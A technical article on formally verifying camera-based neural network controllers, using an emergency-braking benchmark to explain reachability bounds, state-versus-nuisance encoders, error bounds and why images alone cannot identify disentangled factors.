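# Verifying controllers that see images: encoders that separate state from nuisance, and latent dynamics

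## Why standard verification tools cannot handle a controller that sees images

Many machines are now controlled by a neural network that receives a camera image and outputs a command for a brake, rudder or motor. The machine's movement then changes the next image. Engineers mostly test such systems by running them on roads or in simulators and counting the failures. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that testing works on a full-size system but guarantees nothing about untested cases. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no failure can occur from any starting state in a stated set, under any conditions in a stated range.

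Existing tools for such proofs work tolerably well when the controller's input is a short list of numbers, such as position and speed. They mostly stop working when the input comes from a camera. One reason is size, since even a small image is a thousand numbers or more. A more basic reason is that a proof requires a description of the set of images the controller may receive, and nobody knows how to write that description.

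### The closed loop and what a proof must show

Let s be the physical state, meaning the few quantities that determine how the system moves and whether it is safe. Let ξ be the nuisance, which covers anything that changes the image but should not change the action: lighting, weather, the texture of the road. The camera map cam turns the two into an image o, the controller π turns the image into an action u, and the dynamics f give the next state:

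o = cam(s, ξ),  u = π(o),  next s = f(s, u).

The next state produces the next image and the cycle repeats, which is why engineers call the system a closed loop. A good average score for the vision network therefore does little to verify the controller, because a wrong estimate at one step changes the system's state at the next, and with it the image the camera records.

The property to prove is usually a reach-avoid property. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines it with a set I of starting states, a goal set G, an unsafe set A and a time limit of T steps. Every run that starts in I must enter G at some step up to T, and no run may touch A at any step. This must hold for every start and every nuisance, and in the paper's formulation the nuisance ξ may take a new value at each step. A proof therefore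 has to cover sequences that would not occur in reality, such as the light jumping between noon and dusk many times a second.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

An emergency braking system is a standard test problem for this kind of verification. Cai and Koutsoukos built the system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to study how a car might detect unfamiliar camera images (*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). Cai, Fan and Bak turned it into a verification benchmark (*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, 2024).

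A car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance d to that vehicle and the car's speed v. Twenty times a second the camera delivers a frame of 32×32 pixels, in grey or in colour depending on the version. A perception network estimates the distance from the frame, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), turns the estimated distance and the true speed into a brake command u between 0 and 1. So the controller gets the speed for free, and only the distance has to come from pixels. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read out of the released model, in metres and seconds, one step is

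next d = d − 0.05 v,  next v = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u).

(Cai and colleagues give the two braking constants as 0.0042 and 0.009, which are the same quantities expressed per step and as fractions of a 30 m/s speed range.) The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle, so the goal is v ≤ 0 and the unsafe set is d ≤ 0. Starting distances range from 0 to 60 m and starting speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. A 100×100 grid divides these ranges into cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The time limit is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds.

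With these constants, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² even with the brake off, so from 30 m/s it stops within the time limit whatever the controller does, and the "reach" half of the property always holds. The remaining question is whether the car stops short of the obstacle. From about 32% of the starting states it can't, even with full braking at 7.93 m/s², and from about 38% it does so without braking at all. The controller's reading of the image can affect the outcome only in the remaining 30% or so.

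### Following a set of states round the loop

Verifiers work with the reachable set, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes as the union of all states the system can enter from a given set of starting states. Computing this set exactly is rarely feasible, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains the true one and is usually larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the starting region is verified. If it does contain an unsafe state, the region may still be safe, because that state may lie outside the true set. The region is falsified if a simulation starting in it ends in a failure. A region that is neither verified nor falsified is unresolved.

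The simplest over-approximation is a box, which gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound. For example, a cart stands s metres short of a stop line, with s between 1 and 2, and a wall stands half a metre past the line, so the cart crashes if s ≤ −0.5. The controller is a neural network with a single ReLU unit, u = max(0, s), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. At each step, s becomes s − 0.5u. In reality, the cart halves its distance to the line at every step and never crosses it.

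A box verifier handles the network first. For s between 1 and 2, the command u lies between 1 and 2. It then bounds the dynamics. The smallest possible value of s − 0.5u is 1 − 0.5·2 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0.5·1 = 1.5. Repeating the calculation gives this:

| Step | True range of s | Computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
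| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

By the second step the box extends into the wall, so the verifier cannot prove the cart safe, even though it is. The lower bound of 0 at step 1 comes from pairing the nearest cart with the strongest command, which only the farthest cart receives. Boxes keep the ranges of s and u but not which u goes with which s. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a simpler example, a network that computes x − x for an input between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns −1 to 1. In a closed loop, the overestimate from one step carries into the next and compounds.

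One way to tighten the bounds is to split the starting set into smaller pieces. Splitting the cart's box at 1.5 gives a combined range of 0.25 to 1.25 after one step, a width of 1 instead of 1.5. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For example, halving every side of a four-dimensional box makes 16 boxes.

### What the main tools keep track of

The other solution is a richer representation that keeps track of how quantities depend on each other. Linear-bound methods, such as CROWN and its successor α,β-CROWN, enclose each output between two linear functions of the inputs. For the cart, they give the exact range directly. When s is between 1 and 2, the ReLU unit is u = s, so the next state is 0.5s and lies between 0.5 and 1. When a ReLU input x can be positive or negative, the method has to give up some precision. For x between −1 and 1, a common choice is to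 bound the output between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, a slanted strip that covers the kink.

Zonotopes store much the same information in a different form. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. It keeps track of which quantities share an unknown, so x − x cancels to 0. Star sets also allow linear constraints among the unknowns, which lets a tool such as nnenum describe the outputs of a ReLU network exactly, as a union of stars. Mixed-integer encodings are also exact for ReLU networks. They give a 0-or-1 variable to every unit whose input could be either positive or negative, and a solver searches the combinations, whose number can double with each such unit.

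Closed-loop tools combine this kind of network analysis with an analysis of the dynamics. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Verisig, POLAR, ReachNN and NNV as the established tools, all designed for controllers that take a low-dimensional state vector. The paper also shows what greater precision requires. Its braking system differs from the benchmark above (96×96 frames, steps of 0.1 s, 20 steps), and a learned image generator replaces the camera. The table gives the average gap, in metres, between the upper and lower bounds on the safety margin over ten starting boxes.

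| Representation | Gap in the bounds (m) | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| Linear bounds, fast variant | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| Linear bounds, full backward pass (CROWN) | 0.23 | 98 |
| Star sets (StarV) | 0.21 | 149 |

Individual boxes vary widely around these averages, but the tradeoff is clear. Covering a whole set of starting states takes thousands of these calls, so Geng and colleagues settled for the fast variant.

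Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions can also prove properties of a system without following it step by step. A barrier function is a function of the state that is negative on every unsafe state and provably stays non-negative once it is non-negative, so a system that starts on the non-negative side can never become unsafe. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after each step, which under mild conditions forces the state towards the target. Both proofs require a condition to hold for every action the controller might take in a given state. For a controller that uses a camera, this again means every image it might receive in that state.

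### How the error grows on the braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues distinguish two sources of surplus. One-step error arises within a control period, when a method bounds the command and the state separately, as in the cart example. Multi-step error arises between periods, when the method rounds the computed set up to whole grid cells before continuing. They reduce one-step error by joining the dynamics to the networks and bounding the whole step at once. They reduce multi-step error by chaining several steps into one large network and rounding only at the end of the chain.

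On the grey-image version of the benchmark, again with a generator in place of the camera, the joined method with rounding after every step proved no cell safe, not even for a car 60 m away and barely moving. Yet more than a third of the grid is safe with any controller. The method failed because the cells are too large. With the brake off, the car loses 0.13 m/s per step, less than half the height of a cell, so after rounding the original speed cell is still occupied, as though the car had not slowed. Meanwhile, the occupied distance cells spread until they reach the obstacle. Chaining two steps before rounding proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and chaining three proved 2,669. Simulation found collisions in 3,463 cells, not many more than the number in which a collision is physically unavoidable. The remaining 3,868 cells were unresolved.

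Slowing the controller down made the proofs easier. At 10 images a second instead of 20, the share of unresolved cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, and at 5 a second it fell to 3.5%, although the car drove slightly worse and simulation found somewhat more collisions. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues explain that a higher control frequency generally puts more steps into the same period, and each step adds error. The faster controller, which an engineer would prefer, is therefore harder to verify. Chaining more steps together does not easily solve this, because each added step requires another copy of the image networks. At 10 images a second, going from one step to three increased the computation from 125 to 374 GPU-hours, for a system with two state variables.

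### Nobody can write down the set of images

All of this assumes that the verifier has a set to start from. For a state-based controller, that set is easy to write down. For example, "distance between 20 and 20.6 m, speed between 9 and 9.3 m/s" is a box. Cai and colleagues consider the equivalent for a camera, something like "all images with a car 5 metres ahead". These images vary with the model and colour of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and no formula defines the set of them within the space of all pixel arrays. In symbols, the proof needs the set of all cam(s, ξ) with ξ in the permitted range, but for a real camera both cam and the range of ξ are unknown. Geometric models can describe the camera exactly in simple scenes, such as a runway with painted edges, but they do not extend to a street.

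Research on image classifiers offers a substitute called robustness, which means that small perturbations of the input should not change the output. Albarghouthi calls it the most studied correctness property of neural networks. The usual formal version fixes one image and a tolerance ε, and admits every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. This set is a box, so the standard tools can take it as input. The box describes sensor noise fairly well, but it is the wrong shape for changes in lighting, whatever the value of ε.

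Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a frame shows a bright sky at 0.8, a road at 0.5 and a dark car at 0.25. Dusk dims everything by 30%, so the sky drops to 0.56, the road to 0.35 and the car to 0.175. The car is still half as bright as the road and easy to make out. But the sky pixels have changed by 0.24, so the tolerance must be at least 0.24 for the set to contain the dusk frame. At that tolerance, the set also contains a frame in which the road pixels have dropped by 0.125 and the car pixels have risen by 0.125. Both are now at 0.375, and the car has vanished. A controller that correctly brakes for the original frame and drives on when the road is empty therefore violates the specification. The requirement is now false for good controllers, which is worse than being hard to prove. A tolerance below 0.125 would exclude the frame with the vanished car, but it would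 also exclude the dusk frame.

Dimming has one degree of freedom. It changes all the pixels together, so the image moves along a curve through the space of images. The tolerance box is a poor match for this because it lets 1,024 pixels vary independently, and almost every image in it is one that no camera would ever record.

A designer cannot assume that a trained network will ignore the nuisance. Cai and Koutsoukos varied the precipitation setting in CARLA without changing the physics of the braking task. Rain in the image could cause large errors in the estimated distance to the obstacle, and the car could then hit it.

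### Thousands of inputs

The second obstacle would remain even if someone supplied the set of images. The state has two numbers, but a grey 32×32 frame has 1,024 pixel values and a colour one has 3,072. Splitting the input range into smaller boxes, the standard way to tighten loose bounds, is impractical at that size, because halving the range of each grey pixel once produces 2 to the power 1,024 boxes, a number with more than 300 digits. Vision networks are also larger than the networks these tools usually handle. Cai and colleagues note that the networks in the 2023 competition for closed-loop verification tools generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers, and that most of the conventional tools cannot process convolutional layers, which most vision networks use. Earlier work on an aircraft-taxiing problem reduced the input from 216,000 numbers to 128 by shrinking colour images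 of 200×360 pixels to grey ones of 8×16.

If lighting and weather stay fixed, two state variables determine every image the controller sees, so a verifier can split the space of states into small boxes instead of splitting the space of images. Verifiers that use an image generator do this, and it helps, but they still have to compute bounds through the pixels. The generator turns a small box of states into bounds on thousands of pixels, and the controller then reduces these to a single command. Each layer along the way loses some of the relationships between pixels, which is the x − x problem on a large scale.

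Geng and colleagues measured how much of the looseness comes from the vision part. They computed the bounds once as usual and once with a densely sampled range of actions in place of the bound on the vision part, so that only the dynamics contributed error. On average over their four systems, the vision part accounted for 67% to 78% of the looseness. Its share was 36% to 62% for the smallest starting boxes and 83% to 96% for the largest. These figures are estimates, because they rest on sampling and on ten boxes per system, but they suggest that better handling of the dynamics alone would not make the method work for starting regions of useful size.

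### The learned models that stand in for camera and image

Researchers address the two obstacles with two broad kinds of learned model. One generates images in place of the camera, and the other compresses the image to a few numbers for the controller or the verifier to use.

The two main kinds of generator are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and world models. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network learns to distinguish these from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the second network can no longer reliably tell the difference. A conditional GAN also receives a description of what to draw, here the state s. A world model is a network that learns to produce the observations of an environment, often by predicting how they will change after an action. In the verification papers of Geng and Akinwande, the term means only a network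 that draws the camera image for a given state.

Compression usually starts from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder E maps the image to a short vector z, the latent code, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from z. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training adds a penalty that keeps this distribution close to a simple reference, normally a Gaussian. Neither design forces the code to store distance separately from daylight. The code has to hold both because the decoder needs them to rebuild the image, but it can mix them freely.

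## How a separating encoder reduces the problem to a few dimensions

Suppose an encoder separates distance from daylight. Its code has a state block, which estimates the physical state, and a nuisance block, which holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image. If the controller reads only the state block, the image can affect the brake only through one or two numbers. A verifier can then ignore the pixels, provided the error in those numbers has a known bound.

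### The reduction as a proof

Write E_s(o) for the state block and κ for the controller that reads it, so that u = κ(E_s(o)). Suppose there is a bound ε(s) on the size of the encoder's error:

‖E_s(cam(s, ξ)) − s‖ ≤ ε(s)  for every state s in a domain D and every allowed nuisance ξ.

(If the block estimates only part of the state, such as the distance, the comparison is with that part.) Now take a second closed loop, with no camera in it:

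next s = f(s, κ(s + e)),  where e can be any error of size at most ε(s).

Every run of the image loop that stays in D is also a run of this low-dimensional loop. At each step of such a run, the encoder makes an error e = E_s(cam(s, ξ)) − s. By assumption, e is no larger than ε(s), so the same error can occur in the low-dimensional loop. The controller then receives s + e in both loops and issues the same command, so both loops move to the same next state.

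So if every run of the low-dimensional loop avoids the unsafe set, every run of the image loop does too. Likewise, if every run of the low-dimensional loop reaches the goal, so does every run of the image loop. The verifier passes the range of possible readings, from s − ε(s) to s + ε(s), to the controller and then applies the usual tools. On the braking benchmark, it tracks three numbers (distance, speed and the error in the distance) instead of every pixel.

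The encoder's errors might drive the car out of D, where the error bound may not hold, but the verifier can check for this on the low-dimensional loop. Any run of the image loop that leaves D must do so from a state inside D. The bound holds at that state, so the low-dimensional loop could also leave D from there. If the low-dimensional loop provably stays in D, so does the image loop.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues generalised this argument by replacing the interval around s with any set of readings that contains the true one. They applied it to a simulated lane-keeping car whose vision system turns 512×256-pixel images into two numbers, the distance from the lane centre and the heading error. With the vision system replaced by sets of possible readings, they could check C code for the controller and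 the vehicle model with CBMC, a verification tool for C programs. They tested on samples whether the sets contain every reading, but did not prove it. They consider a formal proof hard, if not impossible.

The set of readings need not be centred on the true state. Textbook sensor noise averages to zero, but *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) warns that the errors of vision networks can be heavily biased and can depend on the state. For example, an encoder that always reads between 1.8 and 2.2 m short needs ε = 2.2 m if the set is centred on the true distance, but only 0.2 m if it is centred 2 m below. Hsieh and colleagues fit the centre by linear regression, separately for each region of states. The reduction also works for systems that move continuously. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) treats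 the perception error as a bounded disturbance, together with sensor noise and errors in the dynamics.

The low-dimensional loop includes every behavior of the real system, but it may also include behaviors the real system lacks. Its error can be +ε at one step and −ε at the next, whereas a real encoder in steady rain may err by about the same amount at every step. A failed proof therefore doesn't settle whether the starting region is safe. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by using a separate perception model for each environmental condition, which keeps errors typical of rain apart from errors typical of sunshine. Its models give probabilities of readings rather than sets of possible readings, so the result is probabilistic.

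### How much error a braking car can afford

A simplified version of the braking benchmark shows what the bound means in metres. A car approaches an obstacle at a constant 15 m/s. The encoder estimates the distance every 0.05 s. Once the estimate is 16 m or less, the controller brakes fully, at 7.93 m/s², until the car stops.

Stopping takes 15² / (2 × 7.93) = 14.19 m. The car also covers 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 m between one decision and the next. Suppose the encoder can overestimate the distance by up to ε. At the last decision before braking, the estimate was still above 16 m, so the true distance was above 16 − ε. When the controller brakes, one decision later, the car is 0.75 m closer. It stops in time if

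16 − ε − 0.75 ≥ 14.19,  that is, if ε ≤ 1.06 m.

The result depends as much on the model of the car as on the encoder. The benchmark's own update rule moves the car throughout each step at the speed it had when the step began. Under that rule, the car takes 14.56 m to stop, and the encoder's error can be at most 0.69 m.

In this example only overestimates are dangerous. An underestimate makes the car brake early, which is annoying but safe. Even a large overestimate at 40 m is harmless, because the car should not be braking there. With a decision every 0.75 m, exactly one decision falls between 14.19 and 14.94 m from the obstacle, and it is enough for the encoder's estimate at that point to be within 1.06 m of the true distance. One reason to let the bound depend on the state, written ε(s), is that a single worst-case bound for all distances would reject an encoder that is accurate at that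 point but overestimates badly at 40 m.

The calculation starts from the safety requirement and works back to the permitted error. Hsieh and colleagues do the same with an optimisation solver. For each region of states, they compute how far a reading can lie from the fitted centre before it could push the car out of a set of states that the controller is supposed to keep it in. They then measure how often the real vision system stays within that distance. The share exceeded 90% in some conditions but was low in parts of the state space. They caution that this share is not the probability that the car is safe, because the sampled states and conditions may occur more or less often on the road than in the sample.

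### What the encoder must satisfy

The braking proof is short because the code is a distance in metres. Many learned codes have no units, and a verifier using one has to reason about the code instead of the state. The encoder must then meet five requirements. In the braking example, the error bound and the known dynamics together met these requirements.

One is invariance to the nuisance. For every state s and any two allowed nuisances ξ and ξ′,

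E_s(cam(s, ξ)) = E_s(cam(s, ξ′)).

In practice the two sides may differ by a small, stated amount, and an error bound of ε(s) guarantees that they differ by at most 2ε(s). Suppose the braking car is 14.9 m from the obstacle, and the encoder reads 15.5 m in dry weather but 16.5 m in rain. In dry weather the car brakes at once and stops 0.71 m short of the obstacle. In rain the controller does not brake until its next decision, at 14.15 m, and the car hits the obstacle.

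Invariance is easy to achieve on its own, since an encoder that always outputs zero is perfectly invariant. The code must also be sufficient, meaning that it keeps what control and safety depend on:

if E_s(cam(s, ξ)) = E_s(cam(s′, ξ′)), then some action is acceptable in both s and s′, and s and s′ are either both safe or both unsafe.

A code that contains only the distance fails this test as soon as the speed varies. At 15 m/s the car can wait until it is 16 m away before braking, but at 20 m/s it needs 25.22 m to stop, and the controller cannot tell the two cases apart. The benchmark avoids this problem by supplying the speed separately. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that training an encoder to rebuild images or to ignore standard image alterations does not necessarily preserve the information that safety depends on. If that information is lost, a barrier function computed from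 the code can indicate safety while the physical state is unsafe.

These two requirements are in tension, and a designer who chooses the wrong nuisances can satisfy the first while violating the second. Cai and Koutsoukos could treat rain as a nuisance because their simulated rain did not affect the brakes. On a real road, rain also makes the surface slippery. If the deceleration drops to 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 m to stop, and an encoder trained to ignore rain discards the information the controller needs to brake earlier.

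A verifier that follows codes from step to step also needs latent dynamics f_z that predict the next code:

E_s(cam(f(s, u), ξ′)) ≈ f_z(E_s(cam(s, ξ)), u).

The largest gap between the two sides is the conjugacy error γ. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to carry proofs from codes back to states. The distance-only code fails here too, because it omits speed. From 16 m, a car at 15 m/s is at 15.25 m one step later and a car at 20 m/s is at 15 m, so no function of the distance and the action can predict both. Over the benchmark's full speed range, the next distance varies by 1.5 m, so γ is at least 0.75 m. Speed generally can't be determined from a single frame, so the encoder needs several frames or the controller needs a speedometer. If the code estimates the full state in physical units, the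 known dynamics f can serve as the latent dynamics. The gap is then at most the encoder's error at the new state plus the prediction error caused by its error at the old state.

The unsafe set has to be translated into codes as well. Lutkus and colleagues count a code as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. With nuisances included, this gives

latent safe set = all codes except those of the form E_s(cam(s, ξ)) with s unsafe and ξ allowed.

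For the braking car, the unsafe states are those with d ≤ 0. The encoder can overestimate d by 1.06 m, so a car that is already touching the obstacle may have the code 1.06. Every code up to 1.06 must therefore count as unsafe, not only those at or below 0. This includes the code of a car 1 m away whose distance is encoded exactly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this conservatism using fibers, the sets of states that share a code. In its terms, a single unsafe state rules out its whole fiber.

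Lutkus and colleagues' encoder compresses a state vector, not an image. One of them, Stephen Tu, leads a three-year project to extend such guarantees to systems with cameras and LiDAR. The US National Science Foundation is funding the project until July 2028 through its cyber-physical systems programme.

All of these conditions must be valid wherever the loop can go. For the error bound this means

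‖E_s(cam(s, ξ)) − s‖ ≤ ε(s)  for all s in D and all ξ in Ξ,

where D contains every state the loop can reach and Ξ every nuisance it can meet. Suppose an encoder keeps to the bound on only 99.9% of frames and its failures are independent of each other. Over the benchmark's 238 steps, it will break the bound at least once in 21% of runs. Most of these lapses may be harmless, but the proof no longer covers the run.

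Changes in state alone can make learned perception unreliable, because the network may be accurate only near its training data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as a noisy sensor whose error bound grows with distance from that data. The controller must therefore keep the system near the training data, which it can do only while the errors stay small. For linear systems, the paper derives a condition on the controller that ensures the system stays near the data and the errors stay small.

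The nuisances are harder, since nobody can list everything that might change an image. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) assume that experts can name the dominant factors. They use sets of permitted readings like those of Hsieh and colleagues, which they call perception contracts. Within a chosen safe region, a contract must contain every reading the network can produce (conformance), and no permitted reading may cause the system to leave the region (correctness). Miao and colleagues estimate from data which states could have produced a given reading, and let the controller act on the riskiest of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated safety, the correction prevented the violation in 33. They suspect that the estimated set missed the true state in the other 12.

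*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) drops the fixed set Ξ and treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, then separately validates the resulting guarantee for deployment. This avoids listing the nuisances, but the guarantee must be checked again when the car moves to a place with different weather or roads.

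### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Researchers use "disentangled" for at least three properties, and only one of them supports the proof above.

The most common meaning is statistical. The coordinates of the code are independent across the training data, so that knowing one coordinate reveals nothing about the others:

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) · … · p(zₙ).

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao et al., 2025) cites the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder, as an attempt to reduce the dependence between coordinates. But lighting can still affect the state block when the coordinates are independent. Suppose distance a and brightness b are independent and, after rescaling, both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent, and both shift by 0.71 when the brightness changes by one standard deviation. A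 controller that reads either one will respond to the light. The proof also doesn't require independence. In recordings of a braking car, distance and speed fall together, so an encoder that reports both correctly has strongly dependent coordinates.

The proof requires one block to be invariant, in the sense used here, and a bound on how far that block is from the true state. In an example from Peper and colleagues, a car's code has a "physical" and a "style" branch, and a change in brightness should leave the physical branch unchanged and alter the style branch predictably. Their formal definition is weaker than the proof requires, because it applies to random changes of the image and requires only that the codes have the same distribution. The corresponding training loss penalises the average squared difference, so a few errors can be large even when the loss is low. The nuisance block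 may contain information about distance, which does no harm because the controller never reads that block.

Separate dynamics are a third property. The next state block depends only on the current state block and the action, whatever the nuisance block contains:

next z_s = f_s(z_s, u).

Peper and colleagues similarly ask that predicting the next code and then translating it into physical quantities give the same result as translating the current code first and then applying the laws of physics. A proof that uses only codes needs a property like this to hold, at least approximately. The ε proof does not need it, because it computes the next state with f, which does not depend on lighting.

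Separate dynamics do not guarantee that the encoder's output is invariant to nuisance. Suppose the encoder outputs the true distance d plus an offset b that depends on the light and stays constant during a run. The output then shrinks by exactly 0.05v per step, as the true distance does, so a model can predict it perfectly. But if b is 2 m at dusk, the error is nearly twice the 1.06 m that the braking car can tolerate.

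### End-to-end controllers

The controllers discussed so far are designed to take the state block as input. Many existing controllers are instead single networks that map an image directly to a command, u = C(o). Such a network presumably represents distance somewhere in its layers, but it may not have a layer that consists of a few numbers with known meanings. Training an encoder alongside C proves nothing about C, because C does not use the encoder.

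A verifier can instead construct a low-dimensional stand-in κ that imitates C, but must then also bound the difference between the two:

|C(cam(s, ξ)) − κ(s)| ≤ δ(s)  for every s in D and every allowed ξ.

The earlier proof also applies when the disturbance w is added to the command, so the next state is f(s, κ(s) + w), with |w| ≤ δ(s). If the stand-in κ reads the encoder's estimate E_s(o) = s + e instead of the true state s, the next state is f(s, κ(s + e) + w), and δ bounds the difference between C(o) and κ(E_s(o)). If the controller is built on the encoder, so that C(o) = κ(E_s(o)), w is zero.

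Even a small δ can remove almost all of the stopping margin. Suppose the stand-in brakes fully from 16 m, and the original starts braking at the same moment but may press the brake 0.1 less hard on a scale from 0 to 1. With the benchmark's constants, the deceleration can then be as low as 7.39 m/s². At that rate, stopping takes 15.22 m, and the margin shrinks from 1.06 m to 3 cm.

For controllers that switch abruptly, the difference between commands is also a misleading measure. If the original starts braking at 15.5 m and the stand-in at 16 m, the two cars stop only half a metre apart, but between those points their commands differ by 1, the largest possible amount. A uniform δ of 1 would allow the original to issue any command. Comparing the resulting trajectories avoids this problem.

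In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) tried both comparisons on three standard control problems: a pendulum, an underpowered car on a hill (mountain car) and a pole balanced on a cart (cartpole). They trained small networks that read the state to imitate image controllers, computed reachable sets for the small networks and enlarged these sets by the measured difference. They estimated that difference from 60 simulated runs per region, at 95% confidence, so the result is statistical. The table shows the percentage of safe regions, as judged by dense simulation, that each version verified. In the table, "several" means four small networks for the pendulum and cartpole and ten for the mountain car, each covering part of the starting set.

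| System | Command difference, one stand-in | Command difference, several | Trajectory difference, several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.0 | 40.5 | 79.4 |
| Mountain car | 10.5 | 26.6 | 72.1 |
| Cartpole | 65.5 | 72.4 | 74.5 |

When these methods classified a region as safe, simulation confirmed it at least 97.9% of the time. A poor stand-in therefore mostly caused the methods to leave safe regions unverified. Bounding commands was the more conservative option, because the verifier has to allow for the worst-case difference again at every step.

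These experiments had no separate nuisance, since each state produced exactly one image. To test robustness, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues added random noise to the state before generating the image. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the trajectory version verified 52.7% of the safe regions, down from 79.4% without the noise. Changes in lighting or texture would also have to be included in δ, and a controller that wasn't trained to ignore them may respond strongly to them.

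Replacing the camera with an image generator avoids the need for a stand-in controller. Geng and colleagues do this in their later work on deterministic world models, which keeps the original controller C. The generated images do not have to match the real ones pixel by pixel, as long as C issues nearly the same command for both. The approximation error now comes from the camera model instead of the controller, and a guarantee for the real car still requires a bound on that error.

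## Learning to separate state from lighting, texture and other nuisances

The proofs in the previous section assume an encoder whose state block encodes the distance and barely changes with daylight. Engineers have to train such an encoder on recordings, but images alone do not contain enough information for this. They also need data such as rough distance measurements, a log of the actions taken or a reward signal. Each of these separates state from nuisance slightly differently, and not always in the way a safety proof requires.

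### Why images alone are not enough

The previous section mixed distance a and brightness b, two independent standard Gaussians after rescaling, into two new coordinates that were also independent. Rotating the pair by any angle θ does the same:

p = a cos θ + b sin θ,  q = −a sin θ + b cos θ.

This works because the probability density of (a, b) depends only on a² + b², which rotation leaves unchanged. Suppose an image generator g draws an image for each pair (a, b). A second generator can take p and q, rotate them back to a and b, and draw the same image as g. The two generators produce the same images equally often, so no number of images can show whether the right description uses distance and brightness or two mixtures of them.

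Even a small rotation can cause a dangerous error in the distance reading. Suppose the recorded distances have a standard deviation of 10 m and a controller uses p as its distance reading. When the scene is two standard deviations brighter than average, the reading rises by 20 sin θ metres. The braking car in the previous section could tolerate an overestimate of 1.06 m, so it is in danger once θ exceeds about 3 degrees. Images alone are not enough to determine whether θ is 0, 3 or 45 degrees.

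*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor into every other and leave the distribution unchanged. The factors need not be Gaussian, because we can stretch each one into a Gaussian, rotate them together, and then undo the stretching. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixtures, so its code must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

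The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also allows any generator, whereas real scenes have structure that a method could exploit through assumptions built into the network or the training. The theorem rules out separation only when a method makes no such assumptions.

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the assumptions built into common methods are good enough. They trained six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven sets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and rendered cars. They used six settings of the main training parameter and 50 random seeds for each, producing more than 12,000 models. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Without labels, a designer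 has no reliable way to identify the good runs. Settings chosen for their high scores on one data set matched or beat a randomly selected model on a different data set only 59.3% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

### What a β-VAE keeps

One of the six methods, the β-VAE, is the usual starting point for later work. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|o) ‖ N(0, I)).

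Here q(z|o) is the Gaussian distribution over codes that the encoder outputs for an image o, N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian, and KL measures how far q(z|o) is from N(0, I). For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that carries no information about the image can have μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, which gives a KL of 0. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a KL of 2.3. Training therefore encodes information in a coordinate only if this lowers the reconstruction error by more than β times the coordinate's KL. The hope is that the code with the lowest training loss will give each factor its own coordinate.

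Rotating the standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so it does not favour separate coordinates for distance and brightness over mixtures of the two. The reconstruction error depends on how many pixels a factor changes and by how much. In a 32×32 grey frame, a distant pedestrian might cover six pixels and differ from the road by 0.3. Leaving the pedestrian out adds 6 × 0.3² = 0.54 to the sum of squared pixel errors. Missing a change in daylight of 0.15 across the whole frame adds 1,024 × 0.15² = 23. With β = 1 and a penalty of 2.3 per coordinate, the total loss is lower when the code describes the daylight and omits the pedestrian.

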